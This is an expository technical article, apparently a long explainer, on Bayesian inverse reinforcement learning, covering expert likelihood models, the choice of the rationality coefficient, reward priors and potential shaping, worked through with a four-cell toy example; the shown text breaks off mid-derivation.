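# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the construction of composite reward features

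## The inference problem: from observed choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Bayesian IRL starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions and updates it using the observed behaviour.

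Often a person builds the candidate reward functions from a list of simple yes-or-no properties of a situation, such as "near a red object", and the learner infers a weight for each one. Sometimes the expert cares about a combination, such as being near a red object and a blue object at once. The learner then needs composite features, which join the simple ones with a logical AND.

Inferring reward functions is useful in practice because they are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights, which is harder than showing someone how to drive. They report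 that engineers tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Inferring rewards also works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Markov decision processes

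Nearly all of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made in sequence. At each step the expert is in some state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), which depends on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. The reward function gives the number r(s,a) for that step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: one that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward today. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, as Rawat and Rust do. In Bayesian IRL β usually stands for how reliably the expert picks the better action.)

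A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, either one action for each state or a set of probabilities over actions. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that someone who starts there and follows the policy can expect:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value at every state. To judge a single choice, though, one needs a number for each action. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

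Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′),

in which the first term is the reward now and the second is the discounted worth of wherever the action leads. An expert who never errs picks, in each state, an action whose Q* no other action exceeds.

Observed actions give indirect evidence about reward, through Q*, which combines the immediate reward with the rewards that follow. A driver who brakes early may dislike speed, or may not mind speed and be avoiding a collision two seconds later.

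Papers differ on whether the reward depends on states alone or also on actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Bayesian approach, define it over states alone. They argue that the data usually carry little information about the value of actions and that a richer reward function would invite overfitting. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it over state-action pairs.

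### The inverse problem and its history

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir repeat his definition. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. In MDP terms, the learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward. Abbeel and Ng write this as MDP\R, an MDP without a reward function. The learner also has demonstrations, a list of observed state-action pairs D = {(s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ)}.

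Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two require the expert's whole policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to the data available in practice. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal.

Rudolf Kalman studied this problem in 1964 for linear systems with quadratic costs, before it was called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and control theorists still call it inverse optimal control. Economists came to it separately through dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers people's preferences from their choices over time and to which John Rust contributed in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust show that dynamic discrete choice and IRL have arrived at much the same mathematics. Within machine learning, Bob Price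 and Craig Boutilier proposed a Bayesian method for imitating a mentor in 2003. Ramachandran and Amir added a probability distribution over the reward function in 2007, and Rawat and Rust credit them with the first likelihood-based IRL method in which the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

### Two goals

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish reward learning, where the goal is the reward function itself, from apprenticeship learning, where the reward function is only a step towards good behaviour.

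Reward learning is useful to a scientist who models how animals learn, or to a poker program that needs to know what its opponent values, including an irrational fondness for certain hands. A more consequential use is in economic policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. A model that only copied car owners' present behaviour could not have shown this either. Rawat and Rust recount how economists instead inferred the owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. The economists found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, increase tax revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

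Apprenticeship learning asks for less. Abbeel and Ng suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their unknown weights. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that a policy accumulates on average. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), and if a learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E,

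|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner never has to discover w. Whatever the weights are, the apprentice does about as well as the expert. The number of demonstrations that suffices for this guarantee grows a little faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the chosen features, the apprentice can fall further behind, by an amount proportional to the largest misfit. That is a mild penalty when the feature list is nearly right and no comfort when it lacks something important.

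Even when the goal is only a policy, the usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying the expert is that rewards transfer better to new conditions. Abbeel and Ng point out that a car retracing a demonstrated path would fail on the highway, since the traffic is different every time. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can spoil a learned policy while leaving the reward function as valid as before.

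The argument is sound for the true reward, but the learner may not have it. Two reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well in one environment and, as Rawat and Rust show, imply different behaviour in another. This ambiguity is harmless for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which concerns performance in the MDP where the expert gave the demonstrations. When the apprentice has to act in a different environment, the choice among the candidate rewards matters again, and the gap between the two goals narrows.

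### Why one reward is not enough

Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with an MDP of four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions. The expert takes action a₁ in every state. From s₁, that action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, to s₂ with probability 0.3 and to s₃ with probability 0.3. All other transitions are deterministic. An observer sees the expert keep returning to s₁.

The obvious explanation is a high reward at s₁, but a high reward at s₂ would also explain the behaviour, because taking a₁ from s₁ has a three-in-ten chance of reaching s₂. The same reasoning applies to s₃. Seeing more of the same policy would not help an observer choose among these three explanations.

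Ng and Russell had already put the ambiguity in exact form, and Jordan Alexander sets out their result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Number the actions so that the expert always takes a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the matrix under some other action a, I the identity matrix and R the list of state rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

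(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore compares the states that a₁ leads to with the states that a leads to, and requires the first group to be worth at least as much on average. Every R that passes this test is a solution.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition, because both sides are zero whatever the expert did. Every policy is optimal under this reward, since the agent has nothing to gain or lose. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), experiments cannot rule it out either, because an indifferent agent could behave exactly like an agent with a real goal, however many environments the experimenter tries.

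Ng and Russell added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Their algorithms prefer a reward that separates the expert's actions as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and they favour small rewards, with zeros in most states. This rules out the all-zero answer and keeps the problem quick to solve by computer. The preferences are reasonable, but they are assumptions about what rewards tend to look like, and the algorithms return a single reward function with no indication of how many others would have done as well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that a whole set of rewards still fits when the expert is modelled as noisy rather than perfectly optimal, in either of the two standard ways.

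Bajgar and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single best guess at the reward function hides. Some would remain even with unlimited demonstrations, as in the four-state example. The rest comes from having seen only a few choices, and shrinks as more are observed.

### Bayes' theorem for rewards

The Bayesian answer is to keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each:

p(R|D) = p(D|R) p(R) / p(D).

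Here p(R) is the prior, the probability of reward function R before anyone looks at the demonstrations. The likelihood p(D|R) is the probability that an expert who cared about R would have made the observed choices. Computing it takes a model of the expert, and in the standard one each action has a probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)). The result, p(R|D), is the posterior. The denominator p(D) is the probability of the demonstrations averaged over all the candidates. It is the same for every R, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

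p(R₁|D) / p(R₂|D) = [p(D|R₁) / p(D|R₂)] × [p(R₁) / p(R₂)].

If R₁ makes the demonstrations four times as probable as R₂ does, and the prior gave them equal probability, then R₁ is four times as probable as R₂ after the demonstrations are observed. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, they cancel from this ratio because they don't depend on the reward, so only the expert's choices provide evidence about the reward.

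With this change the learner no longer needs the expert's complete policy, because even one observed choice has a likelihood. An occasional mistake by the expert lowers the probability of the true reward without ruling it out. Ramachandran and Amir also note that the prior can include outside knowledge and that the learner can combine evidence from several experts. However, the answer now depends on two assumptions, the prior and the model of the expert, and with few demonstrations the prior can strongly affect the answer.

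### A walker and four cells

In a small example, a walker steps into one of four cells and the episode ends. Nothing follows the step, so the second term of the Bellman equation is zero, and the Q* of choosing a cell is that cell's reward.

Two atomic features, yes-or-no properties supplied by a person, describe whether each cell is near a red object (a) and whether it is near a blue one (b). The walker dislikes cells near red alone, but of the four possible combinations, it most likes cells near both. The learner does not know this and considers three hypotheses. H1 is the true reward. Under H2, the walker likes blue as much as it dislikes red, so the two cancel in cells near both. H3 gives every cell a reward of zero.

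| Cell | Near red (a) | Near blue (b) | H1 (true) | H2 | H3 | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red only | yes | no | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue only | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The demonstrations are three separate episodes. The walker chooses "both" twice and "neither" once.

Suppose first that the walker never makes a mistake. Under H2 the best cell is "blue only", which the walker never entered, so H2 is ruled out. Under H1 the best cell is "both", so the walker's one step into "neither" rules out H1 as well. Only H3 remains, under which the walker wants nothing. One mistake in three choices has ruled out H1, the true hypothesis, and no further demonstrations could restore it. A usable likelihood therefore has to allow for an expert who sometimes picks the worse cell.

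## Modelling how the expert chooses

To allow for the walker's mistakes, we need a rule that turns the values of actions into probabilities. Almost all Bayesian IRL uses the softmax, and an expert who follows it is called Boltzmann-rational. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists Boltzmann rationality among the most common models of behaviour in IRL.

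### From values to probabilities

Take a candidate reward function R and solve the MDP, which gives Q*(s,a) for every action in every state. Give each action the weight exp(β Q*(s,a)). The weight is positive even for a terrible action, and it grows with the action's value. Then divide by the total weight of all the actions available in that state:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′)).

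The denominator is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the expert's choices are independent of each other once R is fixed, the likelihood of all the demonstrations is the product over the observed pairs:

P(D|R) = Π_(s,a)∈D [ exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′)) ].

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability collects on the best one. For two actions in the same state the normaliser cancels, which leaves

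P(a|s,R) / P(a′|s,R) = exp(β [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a′)]).

At β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an action worth two units more is about 7.4 times as likely.

For the walker, Q* is the cell's reward. Under H1 with β = 1, the four weights are therefore 1, 0.135, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 4.854. Dividing each weight by this total gives the H1 column below.

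| Cell | H1 (true) | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| red only | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| blue only | 0.206 | 0.534 | 0.250 |
| both | 0.560 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| Likelihood of the three choices | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The step into "neither" ruled out H1 when the walker was infallible. Now it is something a walker with H1's preferences does about one time in five. The likelihood of the three choices under H1 is 0.560 × 0.560 × 0.206, roughly four times the figure for H3 and more than eight times the figure for H2. (How probable the hypotheses themselves are depends on the prior as well.)

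### Assumptions about the expert

Ramachandran and Amir state some of the assumptions explicitly. The expert is trying to maximise this reward, not exploring in order to learn, and follows a stationary policy, which does not change with time or experience. From these assumptions they infer that the expert's choices are independent given the reward. A driver who takes an unfamiliar road to find out whether it is quicker violates the assumption about exploration, and one who tires over a long shift violates stationarity.

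Using Q* adds other assumptions about the expert. The definition of Q* uses the true transition probabilities, so the expert must know how the world responds to each action. It also uses a maximum over all later actions, so the expert must plan perfectly, however far ahead the consequences lie, and use the same discount factor as the learner. Oddly, the expert then values each action as if every later choice will be flawless, although the same model has the expert making mistakes at the next step.

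The last assumption is that the expert makes larger mistakes less often. Let an action's shortfall Δ be the amount by which its Q* falls below that of the best action in the same state. In this literature, "near-optimal" means that an action with shortfall Δ is exp(−βΔ) times as likely as the best one.

Under this model, the best action is always the most likely single action, but its probability can still be low. The walker picks the best cell only 56% of the time. If there were a hundred other cells, each worth one unit less than the best, a walker with β = 1 would pick the best less than 3% of the time. The expected loss is still bounded. In a choice among n actions, it is at most (log n)/β. For the walker this bound is 1.39, and the actual loss is about 0.50, since under H1 the walker collects 0.50 per step on average and a perfect walker would collect 1.

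### Strict optimality and random slips

As β goes to infinity, the model approaches the strict optimality that Ng and Russell assumed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the limit, only the actions tied for best keep any probability, so the model rules out small mistakes as well as large ones.

The ε-greedy rule is another way to allow for mistakes. The expert takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With ε = 0.2, a walker with H1's preferences steps into "both" 85% of the time and into each of the other cells 5% of the time. The walker loses three units by stepping into "red only" and one by stepping into "neither", but makes these two mistakes equally often under this rule. Under the softmax, the smaller mistake is about seven times as common as the larger one.

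Which rule is better depends on where mistakes come from. The softmax suits errors of judgement, because a person who misjudges two similar options will rarely misjudge two very different ones. It handles slips at the controls badly when β is high, because a slip may be disastrous as easily as harmless. Suppose the walker once stumbles into "red only". At β = 5 the probability of this is about 3 in 10 million under H1 and one in four under H3, so a single stumble would outweigh much good evidence for H1.

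Mixing the two rules limits the stumble's effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the softmax 90% of the time and choose at random the other 10%. Under this model, the stumble has a probability of at least 0.025 whatever the reward, so it can lower the odds of H1 by a factor of at most about 10, compared with more than 800,000 before.

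Some experiments have used a softmax likelihood even though the demonstrations were ε-greedy. Choi and Kim did this with ε = 0.2 in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their method lost less value than two other methods. They conjecture that the softmax likelihood is particularly robust to noise, but the methods differed in other ways too, so the likelihood may not explain the result.

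### Scoring whole paths

The main alternative to the Q* model, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal total reward are equally likely.

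Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. Two roads leave A, one running straight to B and the other later forking into two routes. The Q* model gives each road half the probability because they are equally good, then splits the second road's half at the fork, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. They object that the Q* model favours routes with fewer forks for reasons unrelated to reward, and that its probabilities change for the return trip from B to A. They add that the policy with the highest reward need not be the most probable one in the Q* model.

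The path model can also take the form of a rule for single actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it with "soft" values:

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a))

P(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)).

This is the Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. At the fork, where two routes are each worth v, the soft value is log(e^v + e^v), or about v + 0.69. The extra 0.69 doubles the weight of the road to the fork, so that road gets two thirds of the probability and each of its routes gets one third, as in the path model.

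The soft expert maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its actions. A state with several good options is therefore worth more than a state with only one. Levine, Popović and Koltun also use this model in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and point out that its expert becomes more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good. The Q* expert has the same property.

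When transitions are random, the entropy of a whole path includes randomness from the world as well as from the expert's actions. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising this entropy would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Maximising causal entropy avoids this bias because it counts only the randomness in the expert's actions. The two entropies are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

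Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The path model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's real route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the Q* model and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. The path model also gave the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average as the Q* model did, so it described the drivers better, even though it predicted their routes only slightly better.

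If the two routes beyond the fork in the three-route example differ by a single side street, a driver might well treat them as one option. Probabilities of 50/25/25 would then be closer to the truth than equal thirds.

The choice between the models is separate from the choice to be Bayesian. Maximum-entropy methods usually return a single reward function, but their likelihood can also be used in Bayes' theorem. For the walker, whose episode ends after one step, the two likelihoods are identical.

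### Scale, shifts and the missing normaliser

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k and dividing β by k leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the same policy remains optimal and every Q* is also multiplied by k. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish an expert who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully. For example, a walker with rewards of 0, −4, 0 and 2 and a β of 0.5 is indistinguishable from the walker of H1 with a β of 1.

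*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same confusion in games, where τ, the inverse of β, measures how randomly the players choose. If the analyst assumes the wrong τ, the inferred rewards are on the wrong scale. Something other than the demonstrations has to fix the scale. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) does this by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1. A prior that gives more probability to rewards of a certain size constrains the scale less rigidly.

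Some changes to the reward have no effect on the likelihood even when β is fixed. The softmax depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so anything that raises all of them equally cancels. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

Every Q* value in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), so the choice probabilities stay the same. Rawat and Rust give this result for soft Q-values, as does *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), and it also holds for Q*. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case. In a task that never ends, this raises every Q* value by c/(1 − γ), and again nothing observable changes.

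The cancellation happens only if the likelihood includes the normaliser. Ramachandran and Amir start with a normaliser Zᵢ for each observed pair, then combine these into a single Z. They treat Z as a constant and leave it out, because their sampling algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions. The denominator of Bayes' theorem, p(D), drops out of that ratio, but the softmax normaliser does not, because it sums exp(β Q*(s,a′)) over the actions a′ and so depends on R.

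Without it, the score of a reward function is exp(β Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)), which can be increased without limit by raising every reward. For the walker at β = 1, H1 scores e², about 7.4, and H3 scores 1. Adding 1 to every cell under H3 leaves the walker indifferent but raises H3's score to e³, about 20, which is higher than the score of H1, the true hypothesis. With n observed choices in a task that never ends, adding c to every reward multiplies the score by exp(βnc/(1 − γ)).

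Ramachandran and Amir do cap rewards at a maximum, which stops the growth. But with a uniform prior, the reward function that gives every state the maximum then scores highest, and under that function, too, all the expert's actions are equally good. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls their exponential form ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later work, including that of Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and Bajgar and colleagues, mostly avoids the problem by using the full softmax, dividing by a sum over actions in each state. That version is the better starting point for an implementation.

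### Setting β

Most researchers fix β by hand. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually set it to 1, often by leaving it out of the formula, or chose another value by rule of thumb. Brown and Niekum report that studies with expert demonstrations had used values from 25 to 500. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

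The choice can change the answer, as the likelihoods of the walker's three steps show.

| β | H1 (true) | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.0000003 | 0.016 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

The demonstrations carry no information at β = 0 and favour H1 at β = 1. By β = 5, one mistake counts for more than two good choices, and the demonstrations favour H3.

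Brown and Niekum found the same danger in a test on 9 × 9 grids. Their demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, and they used the posterior to calculate an upper limit on how much value a policy might lose. For β above 1 and up to 10, the limits were reliable and reasonably tight. With β = 50, the true loss often exceeded the calculated limit because the learner had treated the demonstrator's random actions as evidence of its preferences.

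One can also fit β. Ghosal and colleagues give a person a known reward function, ask the person to act on it, and choose the β that makes the resulting behaviour most probable. If someone had told the walker to pursue H1's rewards, its three choices would have earned an average of 2/3. The best-fitting β is about 1.5, the value at which the model predicts the same average. Because the rewards are known, this calibration also avoids confusing β with the scale of the rewards.

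In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β did nearly as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Part of the reason, which they prove, is that when a person makes a choice worth Δ less than the best one, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

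They also argue that a low β is harmless if the person is perfect, since the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever β is. That proof omits the softmax's normaliser and fails once it is included. If a walker always chose "both", each step at β = 1 would have probability 0.56 under H1, but 0.98 under a reward of 5 for "both" and 0 elsewhere. The simulations do not depend on this proof, and Bajgar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They paired four kinds of expert, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of β. With few demonstrations, assuming an expert less reliable than the real one worked better, and overall a slight underestimate of reliability was safer than an overestimate.

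Ghosal and colleagues then tried calibration on seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. When the learner used these demonstrations, a fitted β gave better results than β = 1. Fitting β made little difference when people only had to say which of two paths was better, a task they did almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that β depends on both the person and the task, so a value fitted with one set of controls may not suit another.

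When calibration is impractical, β can have a prior of its own. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* uses a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, and infers β together with the reward. β is still confounded with the scale of the rewards, so its estimate will partly reflect how large rewards tend to be under their prior.

A low estimate of β may also arise because the robot's list of features lacks something the person cares about, even if the person is not careless. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates β from how efficiently a person pushes a robot towards a better movement, and treats a low value as a sign of such a missing feature.

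### Do people choose this way?

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential form because it met their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". They offered no evidence for it from psychology, but *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites studies in which the model helped to explain how people place bets, where they look in advertisements, and how the brain makes decisions. Brown and Niekum cite others in which it successfully predicted people's actions.

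There is also a theoretical argument for the softmax. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts a result by Ortega and Braun that a softmax is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited effort to put into finding out which are good. β reflects the effort available. On this view, the agent's mistakes are reasonable given its limited effort. However, the argument covers only the effort of comparing actions, and gives no reason to think that people can calculate Q* in the first place.

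The best-known objection, raised by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, concerns duplicate options. In the softmax, the relative probability of two actions never depends on what else is available. Suppose the walker's "both" cell became two identical cells side by side. The probability of entering one or the other would rise from 0.56 to 0.72, even though the duplicate gives the walker nothing new. Real people are unlikely to respond like that, so the way an analyst divides behaviour into actions can affect the inferred reward.

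*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the mismatch between the Boltzmann model and human behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that work with people, especially when they collaborate. The evidence supports the general idea that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. There is much less evidence for the specific claims that mistakes become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose, and that one β fits a person in every state.

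## Choosing a prior over reward functions

At β = 1, the walker's three choices have likelihoods of 0.0646 under H1, 0.0076 under H2 and 0.0156 under H3. To turn these into probabilities of the hypotheses, the learner needs a prior. In a realistic problem, every state has an unknown reward, so the prior is a density over lists of rewards, one per state, rather than a probability for each of three given hypotheses.

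### Five families of priors

Ramachandran and Amir propose five priors. The first four treat the rewards at different states as independent, so the density of a reward function is the product of the densities of its individual rewards. They justify independence by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known.

The uniform prior gives equal density to every reward between −Rmax and Rmax:

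p(r) = 1/(2 Rmax).

A uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for each state suits a learner who knows only a limit on the rewards. It is less neutral than it looks, because each state has only a one-in-ten chance of a reward within a tenth of Rmax of zero. In a world of a hundred states, a reward function that is close to zero almost everywhere has practically no chance. For a learner who does not want to set a limit, Ramachandran and Amir suggest an "improper" prior, p(R) = 1 for every R, which does not integrate to 1.

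The Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems in which most states have negligible rewards:

Gaussian: p(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: p(r) = exp(−|r|/b) / (2b).

Here σ and b set the typical size of a reward under the Gaussian and Laplace priors, respectively. With σ = b = 1, a single reward of 4 lowers the Gaussian log density by 8, while four rewards of 1 lower it by only 2. Both patterns lower the Laplace log density by 4. The Gaussian prior therefore favours many modest rewards, while the Laplace prior is more compatible with a few large rewards among many small ones.

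The Beta prior is meant for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones:

p(r) = 1 / (π √(r(Rmax − r))), for r between 0 and Rmax.

The density is highest at the two ends of the range. However, this version is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. If only a tenth of the states are likely to be goals, a lopsided member of the Beta family fits better, such as the one with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, whose mean is a tenth of Rmax. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* uses a product of Beta distributions with separate parameters for each state-action pair. (The Laplace formula that Ramachandran and Amir print integrates to 2, and their Beta formula lacks its constant. Neither slip affects the posterior, because constants cancel.)

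The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops independence. It applies when neighbouring states are likely to have related rewards:

p(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J controls how strongly neighbouring rewards depend on each other, H raises or lowers rewards overall, and Z is a constant. With these signs, neighbours tend to agree when J is negative. For example, if two neighbouring states each have a reward of either +1 or −1, and J = −0.5 and H = 0, their rewards agree 73% of the time. The rewards also need a limit, or the density can grow without bound as neighbouring rewards grow together.

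Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, including where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Many such differences should not matter much. For instance, once the agent is picking up the treasure, it makes no difference whether the door is locked.

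The researchers generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian ones. The inferred rewards were significantly closer to the true ones under the Ising prior. This supports using domain knowledge when it is available, but the test favoured the Ising prior because the researchers chose it with these games in mind. They also measured only the distance from the true rewards. A well-shaped prior can reduce that distance even where the demonstrations carry no information, and the apprentice's behaviour may not improve as much.

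### The walker's posterior

If the three hypotheses start with equal probability, the posterior probability of each is its likelihood divided by 0.0878, the sum of the likelihoods. The posterior probabilities are 0.74 for H1, 0.09 for H2 and 0.18 for H3.

Now suppose the learner expects small rewards and weights the hypotheses by their Laplace densities with b = 1. The densities depend on the sum of the absolute rewards, which is 3 under H1, 2 under H2 and 0 under H3. The prior weights are in the ratio e⁻³ : e⁻² : 1, so H3 has a prior probability of 0.84.

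The Ising prior can also be applied to the four cells. Cells that differ in one feature are neighbours, so "both" is next to "red only" and "blue only". Under H1, "red only" is worth −2 and "both" is worth 1, and their product of −2 lowers the prior weight of H1. The other products of neighbouring cells under H1 are zero, as are all the products under the other two hypotheses. With J = −0.5 and H = 0, the prior weights are in the ratio e⁻¹ : 1 : 1.

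| Prior | H1 (true): before → after | H2: before → after | H3: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.18 |
| Laplace, b = 1 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
| Ising, J = −0.5 | 0.16 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.33 |

The three demonstrated choices multiply the odds of H1 against H3 by about 4.1, whatever the prior. Under the Laplace prior those odds start at 1 to 20, so H3 stays ahead. If the walker made nine choices in the same proportions, six into "both" and three into "neither", the posterior probability of H1 would reach 0.78. The Ising prior has a milder effect, but it penalizes the unusual property of H1, that being near blue reverses the walker's dislike of red.

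### What more demonstrations cannot settle

More data can overcome an unhelpful prior only where the hypotheses predict different behaviour. Some reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, and the commonest reason is potential shaping, the transformation described earlier with a function h. The usual name for h is a potential, written Φ, and the shaped reward is

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

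The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose a gate has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Walking to the gate adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10. Discounted by that one step, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel.

To show that the cancellation is general, try Q̃(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) as the optimal Q-value for the shaped reward. Put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

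r̃(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ [Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)]

= r(s,a) − Φ(s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

= Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

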